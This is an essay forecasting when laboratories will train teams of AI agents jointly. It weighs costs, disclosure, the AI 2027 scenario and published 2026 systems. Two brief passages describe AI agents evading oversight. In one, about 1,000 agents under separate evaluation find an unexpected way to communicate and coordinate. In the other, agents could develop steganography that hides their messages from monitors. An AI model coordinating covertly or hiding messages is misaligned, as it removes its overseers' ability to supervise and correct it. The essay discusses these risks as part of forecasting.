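Most developers use leading models through an API and cannot change the weights, so they can't train the models jointly. Their reliance on prompting is weak evidence about whether joint training would be worthwhile for an AI lab.

Developers who only write prompts can still benefit from a laboratory's training. Bhabra's software leaves out Kimi's training method but keeps the two delegation tools that Kimi's lead agent practised with. Because the software uses Kimi K2.6 by default, its users' lead agent probably learned to delegate through reinforcement learning.

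Developers with access to downloadable weights can train their own swarms. Hugging Face wants its readers to do this with small, affordable models, but for most products such a swarm would have to beat a well-prompted frontier model to be worth training.

A laboratory can spread the cost of training over many customers. Suppose joint training costs an extra $10 million and saves $1 on every task that a team of agents performs. A laboratory whose customers run 100,000 such tasks a day would recover the money in 100 days, while a company that runs 1,000 a day would need about 27 years. Even the laboratory has limited time to recover the cost, because a new model may replace the trained one within months.

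### Training that laboratories do not publish

Product documentation covers what customers can change, such as prompts, tools and the number of agents, but not training, which is finished before they get the model. Without their developers' technical reports, outsiders would not know that Kimi and DeepSeek use team rewards or train a lead agent. Laboratories that compete on agents have a reason to keep such methods secret.

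Silence is therefore only weak evidence that a laboratory has not trained its agents together. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a laboratory has done so, and a 30% chance that it would disclose this if it had. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 41%.

Outsiders could test how well a model works in a team using its maker's own message board and task list, then repeat the test with equivalent tools that have different names and formats. If the model did much better with the originals, it was probably trained with them. But it could have been trained as a lead agent with frozen subagents, or alone with simulated teammates. Outsiders would need the laboratory's training records to find out whether the subagents also learned from the team's result.

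## Forecasts of when joint training becomes standard

A forecast that joint training will be "standard" by a certain year could refer to a first published experiment, a recipe that outside developers commonly use, or the default at the laboratories with the best models. These events could be years apart, so each needs its own test.

### Three events and how to recognize them

A paper only has to describe a team of language models in which training updated every agent's weights based on the team's final result to count as a first published run. Small research projects had done this by 2025, and Avalon-M1 extended it to tasks lasting hours in 2026.

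An open recipe counts as common once a maintained training library includes a working example and outside developers use it for jobs they would otherwise have done by prompting. The first condition was met by 26 November 2026, when Hugging Face published its guide to training four small agents. The guide is the first part of a series it describes as "aspirational". Its example, sorting numbers, is a demonstration, so it can't show that developers have adopted the method for useful work.

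Whether joint training is the default at leading laboratories matters most for products and is the hardest to observe. A reasonable test is whether at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Moonshot say, for two main models in a row, that the subagents in a released swarm learned from the team's result. Requiring two models excludes a method that a laboratory tries once and drops. Public statements do not yet pass this test. Moonshot has described training only the lead agent, DeepSeek has not said which agents learn from its team reward, and OpenAI's statements are even vaguer. However, joint training could already be the default without outsiders knowing.

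### A thousand copies in March 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives one dated forecast, in a month-by-month scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the March 2027 entry, OpenBrain trains a model called Agent-3 in environments with a few hundred AI chips, an internet connection and some research problems. The model is told that "you and a thousand other copies must work together to make research progress", and more impressive progress earns a higher score.

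This is close to level four, with many copies of one model and one result to grade. The scenario leaves out how OpenBrain divides credit and whether it updates the model on every copy's tokens. It covers only one company's internal training, so joint training might not be the default elsewhere even if the scenario came true on time.

*AI 2027* gives no probability for the passage, and its authors consider the date uncertain. They wrote that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. When they published the scenario in April 2025, 2027 was their most likely year for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were somewhat later. In the scenario, the new training environments appear only after AI has fully automated coding, and in July 2025 the authors made their median date for that step 1.5 years later. The same delay would put the training passage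 in September 2028, though the authors didn't make that adjustment.

Under the forecast's assumptions, automated coding makes the environments quick to build. OpenBrain has better reinforcement learning algorithms, and its models can judge the quality of work that has no single correct answer, which makes the score more informative. The gains from joint training are large because the company runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 and large-scale coordination is one of the model's remaining weaknesses.

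The cost of attempts is a harder problem than the scenario suggests. If each attempt lasts an hour and all 1,001 agents write continuously at Avalon-M1's assumed speed of 50 tokens a second, one attempt produces 180 million tokens. These would cost about $9,000 at GPT-6 Astra's public price. With 3,200 attempts per update, as at the start of Avalon's run, 200 updates would cost about $5.8 billion. The actual cost would be lower, because a laboratory would pay less than the public price and agents spend some of their time waiting. OpenBrain could afford it, since it spends $40 billion on compute in 2026.

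The research also needs chips. If each attempt has 300 chips for experiments, running 3,200 attempts at once takes 960,000 chips, in addition to those that run the agents. A laboratory could use far fewer attempts, but each update would be noisier. In the additive model, a flat advantage makes an attempt by a thousand agents no more informative than an attempt by one, so the forecast depends on either much better credit assignment or a model that already coordinates well enough to learn from few attempts.

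### The record from January to November 2026

The table compares the forecast with runs and systems that developers made public in 2026. The team sizes are the largest that each system allowed or its developer reported testing.

| Published in 2026 | System | Largest team | Who learned from the team's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Kimi K2.5 | 101 | Lead agent only |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 16 | Not disclosed |
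| September | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Not disclosed | Not disclosed, but the reward was for the team |
| By November | Avalon-M1 | 9 | All agents |
| November | *s³* | 4 in training, 16 in tests | All agents |
| November | Hugging Face's example | 4 | All agents |

WideSeek-R1, also from 2026, allowed eleven agents on shorter search tasks.

Part of the forecast came true early. Zarov and colleagues trained a team of agents on long tasks well before March 2027, and before AI had completely automated coding. The Navier–Stokes and Fermat swarms have already used a thousand or more agents each, but neither is known to have run on a model trained in teams of that size.

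The largest published team trained jointly on long tasks has nine agents. Reaching 1,001 would take a 111-fold increase, or almost seven doublings. To get there between the end of November 2026 and the end of March 2027, the largest team would have to double about every 18 days. If it grew tenfold per year, it would reach a thousand around the end of 2028, and if it doubled every year, in 2033. There is no established growth rate to choose between these. A laboratory may also have trained a larger team in private, which would make the gap smaller.

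A laboratory may be able to deploy a thousand agents without training that many together. In the number task, what teams of four learned carried over only to somewhat larger teams. If larger models' skills carried over to much larger teams, joint training could become the default while training teams stayed small. *AI 2027* would then have correctly predicted joint training but overestimated how many agents would be trained together.

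A technical report published by the end of March 2027 would confirm the forecast if it described training hundreds of copies on one shared research score. The lack of such a report would be only weak evidence against the forecast. Stronger evidence would be a laboratory that had automated its coding but still trained its agents separately because prompted teams coordinated well enough.

### OpenAI's cooperative training environments

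OpenAI has disclosed a little about how it trains its models with other agents. In September 2026, Patel interviewed Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the reasoning model o1 and now works on multi-agent systems (*Noam Brown*, 2026). According to a Chinese report on the interview (许, *88小时抵一个人思考4000年*), Brown described GPT-5.6 as the first OpenAI model with a real multi-agent system. Its Ultra mode uses four agents by default.

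Brown made the remark about training in connection with a security incident. OpenAI was evaluating about 1,000 agents separately, but the agents found an unexpected way to communicate and began to coordinate. Brown suspected that they had carried over a habit from training, where they had met other agents only in highly cooperative environments.

This makes it likely that OpenAI already rewards models for working well with others, which would meet an important condition for joint training. But in 许's account, Brown did not say whether every agent in those environments was learning or whether the agents shared a score. A model could learn to cooperate with frozen partners, as Kimi's lead agent does.

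The incident also suggests that cooperation learned in one setting can appear in another. That would make training small teams more valuable, but here it also helped agents coordinate when they should have been working alone. 许 reports that Brown defended training for cooperation by arguing that the alternative was to train agents as opponents that deceive one another. Aligning a thousand cooperative agents is closer to aligning one system. OpenAI's staff disagree about this, so forecasts based only on cost and performance may omit a reason for delay.

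### The bitter lesson

A common argument for expecting joint training draws on "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make use of more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem. If the same holds for the roles, message rules and task boards that people design for teams of agents, agents that learn how to organize themselves will overtake agents that follow a developer's plan.

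Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview with Brown, uses the bitter lesson to argue against agent harnesses. Its introduction attributes every breakthrough in AI to an insight about scaling, most recently that models do better when they can think for longer.

The closest precedent for joint training is reasoning. Developers first got models to reason by prompting them to work step by step, and some sampled many answers and chose the most common one. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason, and Latent Space notes that DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed soon after. Once one lab had shown a clear gain from the method, its competitors had a strong reason to copy it.

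The precedent doesn't give a reliable date, because the result depends on where the count starts. Researchers popularized step-by-step prompting in January 2022, and OpenAI released o1 32 months later, in September 2024. Counting 32 months from Anthropic's June 2025 account of its research swarm gives February 2028. Counting from April 2023, when researchers filled a virtual town with prompted agents, gives December 2025, which has already passed.

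The bitter lesson also can't be used to predict which learned method will win. Training a single model to work alone for longer is a learned method too, as is training only a lead agent. According to 许, Brown gave multi-agent work less than 10% of the credit for the Navier–Stokes proof and attributed the result mainly to a strong general model. If Brown is right, scaling up individual training may do more than scaling up joint training. Brown's figure is a judgement, because OpenAI has not tried the problem with one agent.

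The argument would gain support if a jointly trained team with a simple harness beat the same model in the best hand-designed harness, given equal training compute. It would lose support if a model trained only on its own kept matching the jointly trained team on long tasks.

### Tasks that need a team and are cheap to check

The comparison with reasoning has a weakness. Reasoning models could learn from a huge supply of short problems whose answers a program can check instantly. Brown's own examples of progress in mathematics, as 许 reports them, begin with problems that take a person five seconds, then one minute, then ten minutes. A team is no use on such problems, and Avalon's teams, for example, were slower than a lone agent on very short tasks.

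Tasks long enough to need a team can still be easy to grade. A program can check a formal proof or run the tests on a large piece of software. Most of the compute goes to attempting the task many times.

Developers can avoid this cost by making short tasks, like the number task, that no agent can solve alone. Such tasks are cheap, easy to check and easy to produce in large numbers. Their value depends on whether the skills they teach transfer to real work. Developers could test this by training a team of agents on thousands of such tasks and measuring whether it improves at software or research. A large improvement would remove most of this objection.

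Research is an especially slow task to train agents on. According to 许, Brown considers experiments the main bottleneck in machine-learning research, because training a model takes time and the next experiment often depends on the last one. Adding agents doesn't remove that wait. Brown also put the release cycle for leading models at about two months. If a research attempt took three days and each update waited for new attempts, two months would allow only 20 updates, a tenth of the number in Avalon's run. Overlapping attempts would allow more updates, but more of the data would come from older versions of the model. The slow pace is a stronger objection to *AI 2027*, in which Agent-3 practises on research, than to a forecast about teams that write software.

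### How much training could add

Another objection is that teams gain too little over single agents. 赵 reported in *明天，GPT-5.6最强旗舰Sol将亮相* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 91.9% in Ultra mode. The gain is only 3.1 points, but it removes more than a quarter of the failures. It measures the benefit of using a team, and any effect of training the agents to cooperate can't be isolated because OpenAI has not published the same team's score without such training.

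Speed may be the better reason to train teams. In Patel's interview, Brown explains that a single agent eventually takes too long, since nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. 许 reports that on some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time of one agent at twice the cost. If the work could be divided perfectly, they would finish in a quarter of the time at the same cost as one agent. Better coordination could at most halve both the time and the cost of a four-agent team on those benchmarks, unless the agents also found a shorter way to do the work.

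Halving both would be worth a great deal to a company with many users. *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品* (林, 2026) reported that OpenAI made teams of agents part of its main product line at its developer conference on 29 September. But if training only the lead agent and keeping the subagents frozen already achieves most of the gain, laboratories have little reason to train every agent.

The possible gain from joint training is probably larger for big swarms, because they have more ways to waste work, but it is also harder to measure. In Patel's interview, Brown said that "we don't have very good science" on scaling teams to this size. Comparing 1,000 agents with 10,000 on problems like Navier–Stokes would cost too much to repeat often. A laboratory could adopt joint training because it helps teams of four or sixteen agents, but it would have trouble showing that the benefit is larger for teams of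 thousands.

### Environments written by AI

*AI 2027* also assumes that AI will reduce the engineering work. Once coding is automated, OpenBrain can produce training environments quickly. AI could write new tasks, look for loopholes and repair the graders, which took Avalon-M1's developers a lot of effort.

Cheaper engineering doesn't lower the cost of running the agents' attempts at training tasks. Suppose a training project costs $50 million, with $10 million for engineering and $40 million for compute. Free engineering would cut the total by only a fifth. AI that writes faster training software would save some compute, but a team of agents would still have to spend hours on each long task. The engineering argument is therefore strongest for small developers, who may have only a few chips and no specialists in training agent teams.

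Automated coding also makes prompting better. The same AI that writes a training environment can write a harness, test 50 versions of its instructions and keep the best one. Joint training becomes more attractive only if AI lowers the cost of joint training faster than it improves prompting. If a laboratory could generate team environments at almost no cost and still chose to use its compute on single agents, that would show that engineering had not been the main obstacle.

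### Predictions without a date

Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, published by the investment firm Amplify Partners on 30 November, argues that keeping joint training stable in the long term may require new techniques, such as better credit assignment and opponent shaping. In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account how its actions will change what other agents learn. Virani gives no date or probability.

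This prediction assumes that noise and conflicts between agents will eventually become too great for larger batches to handle. Avalon-M1 trained stably with nine agents and a flat advantage, which is modest evidence that new methods aren't needed at that scale. Its developers doubt that large batches alone would be enough for hundreds of agents, which is consistent with Virani's view. A stable run with hundreds of agents and a flat advantage would count strongly against the prediction.

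Virani also discusses steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary text, which agents could develop when training rewards them for communicating. If this happened often, a lab could no longer supervise a swarm just by reading its messages, and might limit joint training even if joint training raised scores.

Forecasts about AI in general are a poor substitute for forecasts of joint training. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reported that Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20% and gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. Laboratories could make joint training the default years before full automation, since it already works with today's models. They could also reach very capable AI by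 training agents one at a time.

Even specialists have misjudged the speed of progress on narrower questions. According to 许, Brown extrapolated from a tenfold yearly increase in the difficulty of the mathematics that models could do, and expected a Millennium Prize problem to be solved around 2028. OpenAI solved one in September 2026. Forecasters here lack such a measured trend, because the public record of joint training on long tasks consists of little more than Avalon-M1.
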